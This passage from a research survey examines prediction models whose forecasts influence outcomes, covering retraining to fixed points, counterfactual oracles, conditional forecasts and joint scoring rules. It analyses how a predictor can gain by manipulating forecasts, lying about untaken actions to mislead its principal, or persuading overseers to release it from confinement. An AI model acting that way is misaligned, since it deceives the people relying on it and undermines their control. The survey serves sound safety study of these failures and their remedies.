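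Oesterheld and colleagues prove convergence for an idealised version of this training, in which each step follows the average adjustment over the possible results instead of the adjustment for a single one. For training on single results, they point to a similar theorem that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved in 2020. The idealised version converges to a fixed point if it starts close enough and takes small enough steps, and if the reaction at the fixed point is weak enough. With two outcomes, it is weak enough if f has a slope below one there. In the bank-run example, the slope is 0.4 at the 10% fixed point and 0.64 at the 90% one, so both attract nearby forecasts, while the 60% one repels them. Small steps can converge where full retraining overshoots. If readers react against a forecast and f has a slope of −1.5 near its fixed point, full retraining multiplies the error by −1.5 each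 round, while moving a fifth of the way multiplies it by 0.5.

Treutlein and Hudson see two benefits in a predictor of this kind. Its forecasts are accurate, and it doesn't choose among fixed points in pursuit of a goal. The starting point and the details of the procedure determine which fixed point it reaches. In the bank-run example, the score-maximising forecast is a 100% chance of a run, whereas a stop-gradient predictor that starts at 50% settles at 10%. That result is better only by luck, since the same predictor starting at 70% would settle at 90% and the bank would probably fail.

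### Regret and markets

The same division appears in *no-regret learning*, which judges a forecaster by how much more a well-informed rival would have scored. Whether a guarantee of no regret implies anything about honesty depends on how regret is defined. In Oesterheld and colleagues' version, the rival knows the probabilities that the forecaster's reports produced, but not the outcomes, and is scored on the same elections. A newspaper that always publishes 85% scores 0.022 less per election than a rival who reports 74.5%, and this gap never shrinks. Oesterheld and colleagues prove, under some continuity and boundedness conditions, that average regret falls to zero exactly when the average error does. The forecasts need not converge, and could alternate between fixed points forever. In a 2022 paper, Jagadeesan and colleagues instead score the rival on the outcomes that the rival's own forecasts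 would have produced. By that standard the honest newspaper has regret, because it scores 0.018 less per election than a rival who publishes 85%.

Markets also weaken the incentive. Treutlein and Hudson consider traders who each submit one forecast and receive a proper score for it, while the public sees only the weighted average. A trader with a small weight can hardly move the average, so its score depends mainly on its accuracy. For equally weighted traders in the election example, the equilibrium forecast is 85% with one trader, 75.5% with two, 70.9% with ten and 70.1% with a hundred. These figures assume that the traders act separately. A group that coordinated its reports would have the influence of one large trader.

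### Which choice is rational?

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem in *epistemic decision theory*, which evaluates beliefs as if an agent could choose them for their accuracy. Greaves (2013) considered cases where a proposition's truth depends on how strongly the agent believes it. Oesterheld and colleagues note that in some of her examples, agents knowingly adopt incorrect beliefs, though these examples require beliefs about several propositions at once. The election example has the same structure with only one proposition.

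An evidential version of the theory ranks beliefs by how accurate the agent should expect to be, given that it holds them. Because this includes the belief's effect on the outcome, it recommends 85%. Greaves also discussed a "deliberational" causal version. Treutlein and Hudson connect this version to fixed points through the idea of a *ratifiable* choice, which is one that still looks best after the agent learns that it has made it. Only a belief of 70% is ratifiable. An agent that believes 85% knows that the probability is now 74.5% and would prefer to believe that instead.

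The connection between causal reasoning and fixed points relies on Treutlein and Hudson's stated assumption that the agent thinks the outcome depends on its forecast in some non-causal way. Newspaper forecasts affect voters causally, so a causal reasoner who knew this would include the effect and publish 85%, just as the evidential reasoner would. The case for 70% is therefore stronger for private beliefs than for published reports. Someone who knows the true figure is 74.5% would be confused to believe 85%, but could publish it without inconsistency, though doing so may be dishonest.

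### Learning from a sample that reacts

The results on retraining mostly assume that the developer can observe how the whole population reacts. Usually a developer has only a sample, and the people in it may react differently from everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on how wrong a model can be about a population when the sample, the population or both respond to its forecasts. In the worst case, the sample's reaction makes the forecasts come true but the population's reaction makes them fail.

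Suppose an app forecasts whether a user will exercise tomorrow. The volunteers who test it like to live up to its forecasts, so after a forecast of p, their chance of exercising is f(p) = 0.7 + 0.9(p − 0.7). Other people resent being predicted, and their chance is f(p) = 0.7 − 0.3(p − 0.7). A forecast of 85% therefore leads to an 83.5% chance of exercise among the volunteers and 65.5% among everyone else. The developer would see an error of 1.5 percentage points in testing and 19.5 after release. Each round of retraining on the volunteers would move the forecast only a tenth of the remaining distance to the fixed point of 70%.

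Rodemann and colleagues illustrate their limits with German labour-market records from 1975 to 2017. Job centres can use forecasts of long-term unemployment to decide who receives training, which improves people's chances of finding work. As the forecasts are used to send a larger share of people to training, the guaranteed limit on the gap between a model's error in the sample and its error in the population loosens. Job centres that act more on the forecasts can therefore be less sure how good they are. However, retraining on a sample that has already reacted to the forecasts can improve the guarantee. These limits are for the worst case, and actual errors may be much smaller.

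### Why a trained predictor might still seek influence

Stop-gradients explain why a model might learn to report accurately even when influence would pay. The contrary argument, that a trained predictor will learn to steer events, needs several premises:

1. The model's forecasts affect the outcomes that determine its score during training.
2. Some forecasts score higher because of these effects, even after the penalty for inaccuracy.
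3. Training gives the model credit for the effects.
4. The model can learn which forecasts have them.
5. The model continues to behave this way after training ends.

The argument's first premise fails when a model is trained on historical records, because no forecast can change an election that is already over. When a model forecasts live events, the second premise usually holds as well, since honest forecasts are rarely optimal once people react to them. But if people react only slightly, the gain from exaggeration is tiny.

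Whether training gives credit for influence depends on the procedure. A *policy gradient*, a common method in reinforcement learning, samples various outputs from the model and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This method includes the influence term, because a forecast that makes an event more predictable receives higher scores. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the same is true of systems that learn from experience to estimate the score of each possible forecast and then choose the one with the highest estimate. In the election example, both methods lead towards 85%.

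They may take a long time to get there. The expected scores of 70% and 85% differ by only 0.018, while a single forecast of 85% scores 0.955 if the candidate wins and −0.445 if the candidate loses. The newspaper would have to publish each forecast in about 6,300 elections before the difference between the average scores reached twice its standard error. No newspaper covers that many elections, but a navigation system or a lender makes far more forecasts.

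Selection between models can also bring the incentive back. Oesterheld and colleagues, citing a 2020 paper by Krueger and colleagues, give the example of a search over *hyperparameters*, the settings that determine how a model learns. Suppose developers try many settings and keep the ones that lead to the highest total score over a series of forecasts. Even if each model trains with a stop-gradient, the total score depends on how the forecasts changed events, so the search favours settings that produce models that exploit their influence. Developers may not notice, because the training code for each model is unchanged.

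A search over total scores can also make models less *myopic*. A myopic predictor optimises only its score on the present question. Suppose that after the election there is a second one, for which nobody reacts to forecasts. If the candidate wins the first election, the favourite in the second has a 90% chance of winning; if not, the second is an even contest. Honest forecasts of the second election have an expected quadratic score of 0.82 in the first case and 0.50 in the second. A predictor that maximises its total score therefore gains even more by helping the candidate win, and its best forecast for the first election rises from 85% to 91%. A myopic predictor ignores the second election but still publishes 85%. Only a predictor that also disregards its influence on the present question reports 70%. Myopia therefore prevents a predictor from using its answers to raise later scores, but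 not from using an answer to raise its score on the same question. Abram Demski, a researcher who wrote several posts on the subject in 2019, also draws this distinction.

Developers who need policy gradients, for example because they cannot differentiate the score, can restore the stop-gradient with *decoupled approval*, from a 2020 paper by Uesato and colleagues. The system draws two outputs independently, acts on one and requests an evaluation of the other. An output that distorts the evaluation gains no advantage, because the evaluation is of the other output.

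### Predict-O-Matic and self-knowledge

Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a story posted on the web forum LessWrong, started a debate about whether a model has to recognise forecasts as its own to learn which ones have effects. The story is about a prediction machine, trained by something like gradient descent, whose users act on its answers. An engineer in the story argues that an answer is not really separate from the observation it predicts. On this view, the probability of an observation, given that the machine predicts it, is the probability of an event given that same event, which is one. If a machine worked this way, nothing would lead it to favour other answers over self-fulfilling ones.

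John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that the machine would not make self-fulfilling prophecies by default. He argued that machine-learning systems are "dualists" in that they process data about themselves like any other data. The machine's model of the world might include a device called Predict-O-Matic whose forecasts are usually right, but nothing would identify that device as the machine itself. The machine also can't take its own answer into account while computing it, because the answer isn't available yet.

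John_Maxwell draws a comparison with a famous stock analyst who thinks a company's shares are overvalued and will still be overvalued in a month. Before publishing, the analyst realises that the column would cause investors to sell, which would make the forecast wrong, so the analyst looks for a column that will still be true after people have read it. John_Maxwell sees no reason for a predictor to perform this extra check unless someone has built it in.

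Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that training favours simple models. A model that has to predict its own behaviour could store a second description of how it makes predictions, but reusing the machinery it already has would be simpler. It would then in effect identify itself with the device in its picture of the world. John_Maxwell accepted that a model might find its own behaviour unusually easy to predict, but denied that this amounts to awareness of itself as an entity. Neither offered experimental evidence. Hubinger's mechanism also needs training data with enough information about the model to make describing it worthwhile, which is more likely once the model is widely used.

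Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, agreed that a model trained on a fixed dataset would probably remain a dualist, but argued that one trained on live forecasts would not, because training would favour a model that understood its own effects and found fixed points. The distinction between fixed and live data is sound, but the conclusion about fixed points needs correcting. Trial and error on live forecasts favours the forecast with the highest score, which in the election example is 85% rather than the fixed point of 70%. Ordinary gradient training, which ignores the forecast's effects, leads to the fixed point.

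Self-fulfilling forecasts can also emerge without self-knowledge. Vanessa Kosoy described a predictor that answers either A or B in each round. If it answers A, then A happens 99% of the time, and if it answers B, then B always happens. The predictor assumes that A has the same unknown probability in every round, estimates it from past results, and answers A at random with the estimated probability. Because A happens only 99% as often as the predictor answers it, the estimate declines, and Kosoy argues that the predictor eventually answers only B.

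How soon this happens depends on the learning rule. A predictor that refits its estimate only to the latest results would halve its share of A answers after about 69 refits. One that weights its whole history equally would, on average, need that history to grow by a factor of about 2^100 to halve its share. If A came true only 90% of the time, that factor would fall to about a thousand. The example shows that a predictor can drift towards a self-fulfilling answer without a goal or a self-model, but also that a small advantage may never matter in practice.

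People can strengthen the drift. Demski's example is a person who tends to do whatever the machine predicts and often asks it what he will do next. The forecasts make his behaviour more regular, the machine learns the regularities, and its next forecasts work even better as instructions for him. Their interaction reaches a fixed point even though no part of the machine searches for one.

### Belief in a reliable predictor

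John_Maxwell had offered a prize to the first commenter who could explain clearly how a dualist predictor might go wrong. The winner, Bunthut, imagined a predictor with a crude belief about the metal box on the user's desk, which is in fact the predictor itself. It believes the box makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips. The user asks how likely his digital records are to survive for a hundred years. That depends on how well he protects them, which depends on the box's answer. The predictor therefore works out which answers would fulfil themselves and which of those would lead to the most paperclips. A low probability would make the user keep more records on paper, which would require more paperclips, so the predictor reports the lowest self-fulfilling probability. The report is accurate, and the crude belief about the box is true because the predictor held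 it.

This shows that a dualist predictor can steer events while trying only to predict accurately. It doesn't explain how a predictor would come to hold such an odd belief, and one that started with a more ordinary belief would give a less unusual answer.

John_Maxwell's own follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, requires the machine to hold a much more natural belief, that some predictor exists whose forecasts always seem to come true. That predictor need not be the machine itself. Suppose predictors A and B are side by side, and A does not know that it exists.

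1. A has records which suggest that B is extremely accurate.
2. A makes forecasts by drafting a story of the future and revising it until it is as plausible as possible.
3. An important person will soon consult B and act on its answer, so a plausible story must include a forecast by B.
4. A story in which B is wrong looks implausible, so A changes B's forecast to match the events in the story.
5. The new forecast would lead the person to act differently, so A has to change the events as well.
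6. The revisions stop when B's forecast and the events agree, which is a fixed point.

In a comment on the same post, John_Maxwell came to doubt that this would necessarily happen. Correcting B's forecast makes that part of the story more plausible, but it may make the person's reaction less plausible, so that the story as a whole doesn't improve. The story with a fixed point is still among the most plausible, so a thorough search would tend to find it, but a search that accepts only small improvements might get stuck. He also noted that *beam search*, which develops many versions of a text in parallel and drops the improbable ones, could also produce such a story by discarding every version in which B turns out to be wrong.

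The argument therefore shows that removing a model's knowledge of itself is not enough. But it depends on a search over whole stories, because a predictor that produced its answer in a single pass would have no such loop. The loop also leads to fixed points rather than to the exaggerated forecasts that maximise a score. In the bank-run case, A could settle on a story in which B forecasts either 10% or 90%, depending on which seemed more plausible for other reasons.

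The follow-up describes two more ways to reach a fixed point, both of which resemble repeated retraining. In the first, users keep asking the same question and the machine learns of its latest answer each time, so each new answer responds to the previous one. In the second, the machine simulates itself, the simulated machine does the same, and so on until the innermost copy runs out of computing power. If that copy returns 0% in the election example, the copy around it predicts 49%, the next 63.7%, and the next 68.1%. With enough layers, the outermost machine would report almost exactly 70%, without ever searching for a self-fulfilling answer.

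### From historical data to live forecasts

A predictor trained only on historical records never receives a reward for influence. Treutlein and Hudson suggest that it may learn an accurate model of the world and match its forecasts to that model without learning to choose forecasts for their effects. But once people begin to act on its forecasts, an accurate model of the world would include the effects of those forecasts, and nothing in training would have determined how the predictor should respond to those effects.

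Treutlein and Hudson describe this as a game between two parts of the predictor. One part chooses a forecast p that scores well against the current estimate q of the outcome probabilities. The other chooses the estimate q that best fits f(p), the probabilities that would follow from the forecast. If each part takes the other's choice as given, the only equilibria are fixed points. If the forecasting part moves first and accounts for how the estimate will respond, it chooses the performatively optimal forecast instead.

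Historical data cannot distinguish between these two arrangements, because when nobody can react to a forecast, f is flat and both parts give the same honest answer whichever moves first. A model could therefore pass every test on past elections and still publish 85% in its first live one. Assuming that behaviour carries over from training doesn't help much here, because two models that behave identically in training would behave differently afterwards. One arrangement might be simpler and so more likely to be learned, but nobody in this debate has measured which one real training produces.

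Internal search adds further uncertainty. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that, on new questions, a model may pursue a different objective from the one its training rewarded. Kosoy raises the more speculative possibility that one of the hypotheses a powerful predictor considers could describe an intelligent agent. Such an agent could make correct forecasts until the predictor trusted it, and then make one with irreversible consequences. A stop-gradient would not prevent this, because the agent would have gained the predictor's trust through accuracy alone.

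A predictor that reliably reports fixed points might still influence the world while finding one, and that fixed point might be bad. Treutlein and Hudson therefore think oracles are safest when they forecast only things they cannot influence.

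## Counterfactual and conditional forecasts

Some useful forecasts, such as those of elections or bank runs, can influence the outcomes they predict. Two designs aim to let a principal ask for such forecasts. A counterfactual oracle receives a score only when nobody reads its answer. A conditional predictor forecasts what would follow from each action open to the principal, who then chooses one.

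### Scoring only unread answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed the *counterfactual oracle*, which answers as if nobody would ever read its answer, although people usually do. Each question goes through the same steps:

1. The principal asks about something measurable, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle answers. With a small probability, a random device then erases the answer.
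3. After an erasure, nobody sees the answer. An automatic system keeps a copy, waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle according to a proper scoring rule.
4. If no erasure occurs, the oracle gets zero and shuts down. Only then does the principal read the answer.

The expected reward is the probability that the answer is erased multiplied by the expected score if it is. Readers can't react to an erased answer, so under a proper scoring rule the best answer is an honest estimate of what would happen if nobody read it.

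In the election example, suppose the candidate has a 70% chance if the newspaper publishes nothing, and the device erases 1% of forecasts. Under the quadratic rule, the expected reward is 0.01 × 0.58 = 0.0058 for a forecast of 70% and 0.01 × 0.535 = 0.00535 for a forecast of 85%. In the other 99% of cases, a forecast of 85% would make the result more predictable, but the oracle gets zero whatever happens.

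Armstrong and O'Rourke were concerned with a worse danger than exaggerated election forecasts, which was that an oracle might persuade people to release it from confinement. They assumed that at least one possible answer would do this and that release would bring the oracle the highest possible reward, so an ordinary oracle would give that answer. A counterfactual oracle gains nothing from it, because the episode ends with a reward of zero before anyone can be persuaded. The argument holds only if the oracle cannot manipulate the automatic scoring system.

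Erasure works in more cases than a stop-gradient, which works only when training differentiates the score of a recorded outcome. Under erasure, a predictor that learned by trial and error could try every possible forecast and still find no reward for influencing readers. But this holds only if the predictor is myopic, because a published forecast could make the world more predictable and so raise the score of a later, erased one.

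### What erasure costs

The oracle learns only from erased answers. If 1% of answers are erased, 1,000 scored answers require about 100,000 questions, and the principal never sees those 1,000 answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest asking several questions at once and adding up the scores, so that each erasure provides more feedback. They also point out that the outcome has to be measurable after an erasure. For example, an oracle can usefully forecast whether a medical treatment will work only if doctors still test the treatment without seeing the forecast.

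Another drawback is that the oracle forecasts what would happen if its answer were not published. In the wheat example, suppose the chance of a glut is 80% when growers see no forecast. The oracle answers 80%, but publishing that answer lowers the chance to 32%. This may suit someone who wants a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want forecasts that prevent what they predict. A newspaper that wants its published figure to be right would need a different design.

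Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the gap between counterfactual predictions and actual outcomes by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. If people did see it, a company's profit was 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. An accurate published prediction would have been 10.5, the fixed point. The network's error fell to zero on erased predictions, which nobody saw, but not on published ones. The experiment confirms that the network learns to predict what would happen if nobody saw its prediction. It doesn't test whether erasure prevents manipulation, because the network was trained only on erased cases and couldn't have been rewarded for influencing outcomes through published predictions.

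*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the "planning world", the model of the world that the system uses to choose its answers, so the principal loses no answers. But the quality of the answers depends on how well that model describes what happens when nobody reads them, and without real erasures there is less evidence for checking the model.

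### Worlds with other predictors

Erasing an answer prevents people from reacting to it, but they may react to another forecast of the same event. Suppose a newspaper asks an oracle to forecast an election, the answer is erased, and the newspaper asks a second oracle the same question. Voters will probably read the second answer. If the first oracle anticipates this, it will forecast an election in which voters have seen a forecast, which the design was supposed to avoid. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking the question again after an erasure.

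A principal can't enforce this rule on everyone else's predictors. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, examine this problem for large language models, which they treat as predictors of what observers of the world would see. The principal steers such a model by giving it an observation, such as the opening of a document, and having it predict what would come next. To imitate erasure, the principal could supply evidence that nobody reads the model's output. But people rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so the model might then make predictions for a world where something strange has happened, such as a deceptive AI taking control.

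Hubinger and colleagues prefer a public commitment to ignore the model's output whenever a random number generator produces a certain number. The principal then asks the model about a world in which the generator produced that number. This makes the situation less strange, though the model might still suspect that someone had tampered with the generator.

Their more serious objection is that other predictors may work out what this one would have answered, and people may act on those predictors' forecasts. The problem is particularly clear with copies of the same model. Suppose two newspapers ask identical copies about the election. The first newspaper's answer is erased, and voters read the second's. If the first copy takes the second copy's answer as given, it should report the probability that results from that answer, and the two copies agree only at 70%. If it instead assumes that the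 second copy will give the same answer it does, a forecast of 85% looks better, as it does to a predictor whose own forecast is published.

Selection can have the same effect on models that never reason about copies. If developers keep whichever model scores best on erased answers, a model whose copies all say 85% beats one whose copies all say 70%, because its published forecasts make the elections more predictable. A developer could solve this by using one random draw to decide whether to erase every copy's answer. But that draw would not erase the answers of other companies' models, which may have learned similar habits from similar data.

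Restricting questions to the past also helps only partly. A model can't cause past events, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that it may take its own existence into account and assign more probability to versions of the past that led to its creation. It may also treat its answers as evidence of similar models' past outputs. The researchers conclude that the principal probably has to ask about worlds with no powerful AI systems.

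This would also address a danger unrelated to influence. If a powerful AI with harmful aims is the most likely author of a text, an accurate prediction of the text shows what that AI would write. Asking for unusually good work makes an AI author more likely. Hubinger and colleagues note that an exceptionally strong game of chess would have come from exceptional human players in 1990, but almost certainly from a machine in 2022. Erasure offers no protection here, since a more accurate prediction may be more harmful.

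Excluding such authors is difficult because a hostile AI could fake an observation. Suppose a model gives a 1% probability to a hostile superintelligence that already exists and would fake whatever the principal asks about. The principal then describes an event that otherwise has a probability of one in a thousand, such as a disaster that halts chip production and so delays AI. Given that observation, the probability of the hostile superintelligence rises to about 91%. This result depends heavily on the assumption that it would fake this particular event. If the chance of that were only 1%, the probability would be about 9%.

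Hubinger and colleagues provide little experimental evidence for these concerns. In one example, a version of GPT-3.5 wrote an article about the future of AI and attributed it at the end to "an AI writer". They acknowledge that the model's later training may have encouraged it to describe itself as an AI. The example suggests that a model can treat an AI as the author of its text, but not that it would choose a forecast because of the effects the forecast would have.

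### Forecasts conditional on an action

A forecast often affects an outcome only by changing what somebody does. Another way to deal with this influence is to make conditional predictions, with a separate forecast for each possible action. The predictor may still affect which action the principal takes, but not what follows from that action.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates this with a simplified epidemic in which policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%. Many infections always occur without distancing and never occur with it. No single forecast can be correct, because a forecast above 50% leads to distancing, which prevents the infections, and a lower forecast lets them happen. A pair of conditional forecasts can be correct if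 it gives many infections a 100% chance without distancing and a 0% chance with it. The policymakers read both forecasts, impose distancing, and see few infections.

Boeken and colleagues call the outcome *forecast-invariant* if its probability, given the action, is the same whatever the forecast. To check this, they draw a causal graph, in which arrows show what affects what. The condition holds if every route from the forecast to the outcome runs through the action and nothing hidden affects both the action and the outcome.

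Suppose a hospital asks for a patient's chance of recovery with and without surgery. If the patient reads a gloomy forecast and gives up physiotherapy, the forecast affects recovery without changing the choice of treatment. The hospital could ask for forecasts conditional on both surgery and physiotherapy, but it would have to know that the forecast can affect recovery through physiotherapy. Boeken and colleagues prove that the causal graph alone guarantees that a correct forecast exists exactly when the variables in the condition block every route from the forecast to the outcome. If a route stays open, a correct forecast may still exist, as in the election example, where the fixed point is a correct forecast.

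### How manipulation returns

Even when a correct conditional forecast exists, reporting it may not earn the predictor the highest expected score. *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (Othman and Sandholm, 2010) shows this with an example in which action 1 has a 50% chance of success and action 2 has a 25% chance. The principal takes whichever action has the higher forecast, and the predictor receives a logarithmic score for that action's forecast.

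If the predictor is honest, the principal takes action 1, and the expected score is ln 0.5 = −0.693. Suppose the predictor instead claims that action 1 has a 20% chance of success and honestly reports 25% for action 2. The principal then takes action 2, and the expected score is 0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 = −0.562. The lie raises the predictor's score and halves the principal's chance of success. Nobody discovers the lie because the principal never takes action 1, so its outcome is never observed.

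The predictor gains here because failure under action 2 is easier to predict than a coin toss. A market can create another reason to lie. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who uses a market to choose between two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert thinks the right figures are 70% and 80%, and the market pays for improvements on its previous forecast. If the manager hires B, the expert earns nothing for knowing more about A. The expert can therefore push B's forecast below 70%, get A hired, and collect the reward for raising A's forecast to 70%. The expert loses no money on the false forecast for B, because the manager never finds out how B would have done.

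Othman and Sandholm showed that when a principal always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule can make honesty about every action strictly better than all alternatives. They also showed that a suitable rule can still get a single predictor to reveal which action is best. In a market with several experts, no rule gives each of them a reason to report honestly, even if they consider only the score for their current report.

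Chen and colleagues extend the result to every decision rule that sometimes gives an action no chance of being chosen. To see why, suppose the principal is certain to take action 1. Two predictors agree about action 1, but one thinks action 2 has a 25% chance of success and the other thinks 30%. Both expect the same score from any given report, so honest reporting can't be strictly best for both. If reporting 25% scores at least as well as reporting 30%, the predictor who believes 30% does at least as well by reporting 25%. If it scores worse, the predictor who believes 25% gains by reporting 30%.

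### Randomising the decision

Chen and colleagues' 2011 remedy is to give every action some chance of being taken and divide the score by the probability of the action taken. An action with a 10% chance counts ten times as much when it occurs, which on average offsets how rarely it occurs. The predictor's expected score is then the sum of the scores for all the forecasts, so it no longer depends on which action the principal is likely to take.

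Suppose the principal in Othman and Sandholm's example takes the action with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other action 10% of the time.

| Arrangement | Expected log score for honesty | Expected log score for the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the action with the higher forecast | −0.693 | −0.562 |
| Take it 90% of the time, ordinary score | −0.680 | −0.598 |
| Take it 90% of the time, score divided by the action's probability | −1.255 | −1.479 |

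If actions are randomised but the score is not adjusted, the predictor still scores better by lying. With the adjustment, lying lowers its score by 0.224, because the false forecast for action 1 now counts in full.

Chen and colleagues prove that rules of this kind exist if and only if every action has some chance of being taken. The principal must therefore be willing to take actions that look bad. In the example this lowers the chance of success only from 50% to 47.5%, but a hospital could not perform a harmful operation on 10% of patients to elicit honest predictions. Making the bad action rarer increases the multiplier. At a probability of one in a million, the score is multiplied by a million, and Chen and colleagues show that the principal's possible loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. In training, such large but rare rewards would also make the signal very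 noisy.

### Paying for good results

In 2020, Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed a remedy that lets the principal always take the action that looks best. The principal pays the predictor in proportion to the principal's own *utility*, a number that measures how good the result is. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, an honest predictor in the example leads the principal to take action 1 and can expect a payment of 0.5. Lying would lead the principal to take action 2 and reduce the expected payment to 0.25.

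The predictor now has a reason to reveal the best action, but not to give accurate probabilities. A report of 90% for action 1 and 0% for action 2 receives the same 0.5 as the honest report. Boeken and colleagues partly correct this by adding a small accuracy bonus. The bonus has to be smaller than the difference in expected utility between any two actions, so that the predictor never gains by recommending a worse action to collect it.

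The two actions in the example differ by 0.25, so the bonus can be 0.2 × (1 − the squared error of the forecast for the action taken), which is at most 0.2. Honest forecasts give the predictor an expected total of 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65. Reporting 90% for action 1 lowers this to 0.618, and the lie that leads the principal to take action 2 lowers it to about 0.41. The forecast for action 2 can still be any number below 50%, because the principal never tests it. The principal also has to know in advance how far apart the actions are.

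The larger objection to utility payments is that the predictor then benefits from good results, and so from any other way it has of producing them or making them look good. Hubinger and colleagues observe that if a principal could specify which outcomes were desirable and reward forecasts that brought them about, the result would in effect be an agent rather than a predictor. That may be acceptable for a consultant choosing between two marketing campaigns, but it undermines the case for oracles, which is that a system without goals in the world should be safer.

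### Scoring only the error

The utility remedy requires the principal to choose the action with the highest expected utility. Boeken and colleagues prove that when the principal may react to forecasts in other ways, ordinary proper rules can fail even for the action the principal takes.

Suppose a patient has a 90% chance of recovery with surgery and 50% without it, and surgeons operate only if the forecast for surgery is at least 95%. If the forecaster is honest, the surgeons don't operate, and the forecaster's expected quadratic score is 0.5. If the forecaster reports 95%, they operate, and the expected score is 0.815. This exaggeration may help the patient, but it misleads the surgeons about the risk of the operation they perform. Boeken and colleagues call a forecast *observationally correct* if it is right for every action that has some chance of occurring. The 95% forecast fails this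 standard because the surgery takes place. The lie in Othman and Sandholm's example meets it because the lie concerned only action 1, which was not taken.

Their alternative is to remove the reward for predictability. The expected squared error of a forecast p for an event with probability q is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second part is the uncertainty that would remain even if the forecast were perfect, and a predictor can reduce it by steering towards easier questions. Boeken and colleagues penalise only the first part. The principal doesn't know q, but can estimate this penalty from several independent outcomes that follow the same forecast. If the event occurs in a share r of n cases, the estimate is

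(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

For example, if the forecast is 70% and six of ten patients recover, the estimate is 0.01 − 0.24/9 ≈ −0.017, which is negative even though the true penalty can't be. With samples of two or more, the estimates average out to the true penalty, so a predictor that minimises its expected penalty should report an observationally correct forecast if one exists.

This method also works for ordinary forecasts that people react to. In the election example, a forecast of 85% has a penalty of 0.105² = 0.011, and the fixed point of 70% has none. This is consistent with the earlier theorem that no proper rule always makes fixed points optimal, because that theorem concerns scores based on a single outcome. An election happens only once, however, so the method suits a lender with thousands of customers better than a newspaper. The method also doesn't determine which fixed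 point the predictor reports. In the bank-run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all have a penalty of zero.

Conditional forecasts can also make retraining much simpler. In the election example, the newspaper needed several rounds to approach 70%. If the outcome is forecast-invariant and every action always has some chance of occurring, the outcome's probability given the action stays the same across rounds. Boeken and colleagues show that one complete refit then gives a correct forecast that further retraining would not change. Their proof assumes that the model can represent the true probabilities and that there is enough data to learn them.

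Again, every action must sometimes occur. If a model wrongly gives action 1 a 20% chance of success and the principal always chooses the action with the higher forecast, nobody takes action 1, and no later data can correct the mistake. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that forecast-invariance may also be hard to justify in practice. A hospital can randomise treatments to find out how they work, but it can't easily rule out that a forecast reaches patients by some route it has overlooked. Hudson (2025) instead addresses the missing comparison by having several predictors compete.

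## Scoring predictors against each other

A single predictor can give a false forecast for an action without losing points if the forecast keeps the principal from taking that action. A second predictor with accurate information could give a more favourable forecast, and if the principal then took the action, the first predictor would lose points. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) builds on this idea by combining a score that sets predictors against each other with a rule for choosing an action when their forecasts conflict.

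### The joint score

Each predictor first gets an ordinary proper score for its forecast about the action that the principal took. Its joint score is this number minus the average of the other predictors' scores. With n predictors,

joint score of predictor i = s(pᵢ, q) − (sum of s(pⱼ, q) over the other predictors)/(n − 1).

Here pᵢ is predictor i's forecast for the action taken, q is the true distribution over outcomes after that action, and s is a strictly proper scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike. Joint scores always sum to zero, so a predictor can gain only what others lose.

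Kilgour and Gerchak (2004) had already used this formula in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, paying each forecaster their own score minus the average score of the others. They intended it for bets among several people and surveys with a fixed budget, where it helps that the payments sum to zero.

The score has to depend on the size of the difference between predictors, not just on which one scores higher. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* finds that a forecaster trying to beat a rival should typically exaggerate towards 0% or 100%. Suppose two forecasters both believe that rain has a 70% chance, and one reports 70%. The other can report 71% and finish ahead 70% of the time, though by a tiny margin. Under the joint quadratic score, this exaggeration lowers its score by 0.0002 on average. A developer who kept whichever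 model won more often would therefore select for exaggeration.

### Following the more favourable forecast

For each action, Hudson's principal considers only the most favourable forecast from any predictor, then chooses the action whose forecast is best. Hudson first called this the *optimistic-max* rule, but renamed it in the conference version of the paper (Hudson, 2025) and described it there as independent of suboptimal alternatives.

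The table applies the joint score to Othman and Sandholm's example, in which action 1 has a 50% chance of success and action 2 has a 25% chance. Two predictors, A and B, both report 25% for action 2, and the lie is again to report 20% for action 1.

| Forecasts for action 1 | Action taken | A's log score | B's log score | A's joint score | B's joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both report 50% | 1 | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0 | 0 |
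| A reports 20%, B reports 50% | 1 | −0.916 | −0.693 | −0.223 | +0.223 |
| Both report 20% | 2 | −0.562 | −0.562 | 0 | 0 |

If A lies alone, the principal follows B's forecast and takes action 1 anyway, so A loses 0.223 to B. If both lie, the principal takes action 2, which is easier to predict, and both log scores rise by 0.131. The rise cancels out of the joint scores, so neither predictor benefits. Either could gain 0.223 by going back to 50%, which would make the principal take action 1 and leave the other with a bad forecast.

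The result in the last row depends on the principal's optimism. A pessimistic principal, who followed the least favourable forecast, would still take action 2 after one predictor corrected its report. That predictor would gain nothing from the correction, so neither would have an incentive to stop lying.

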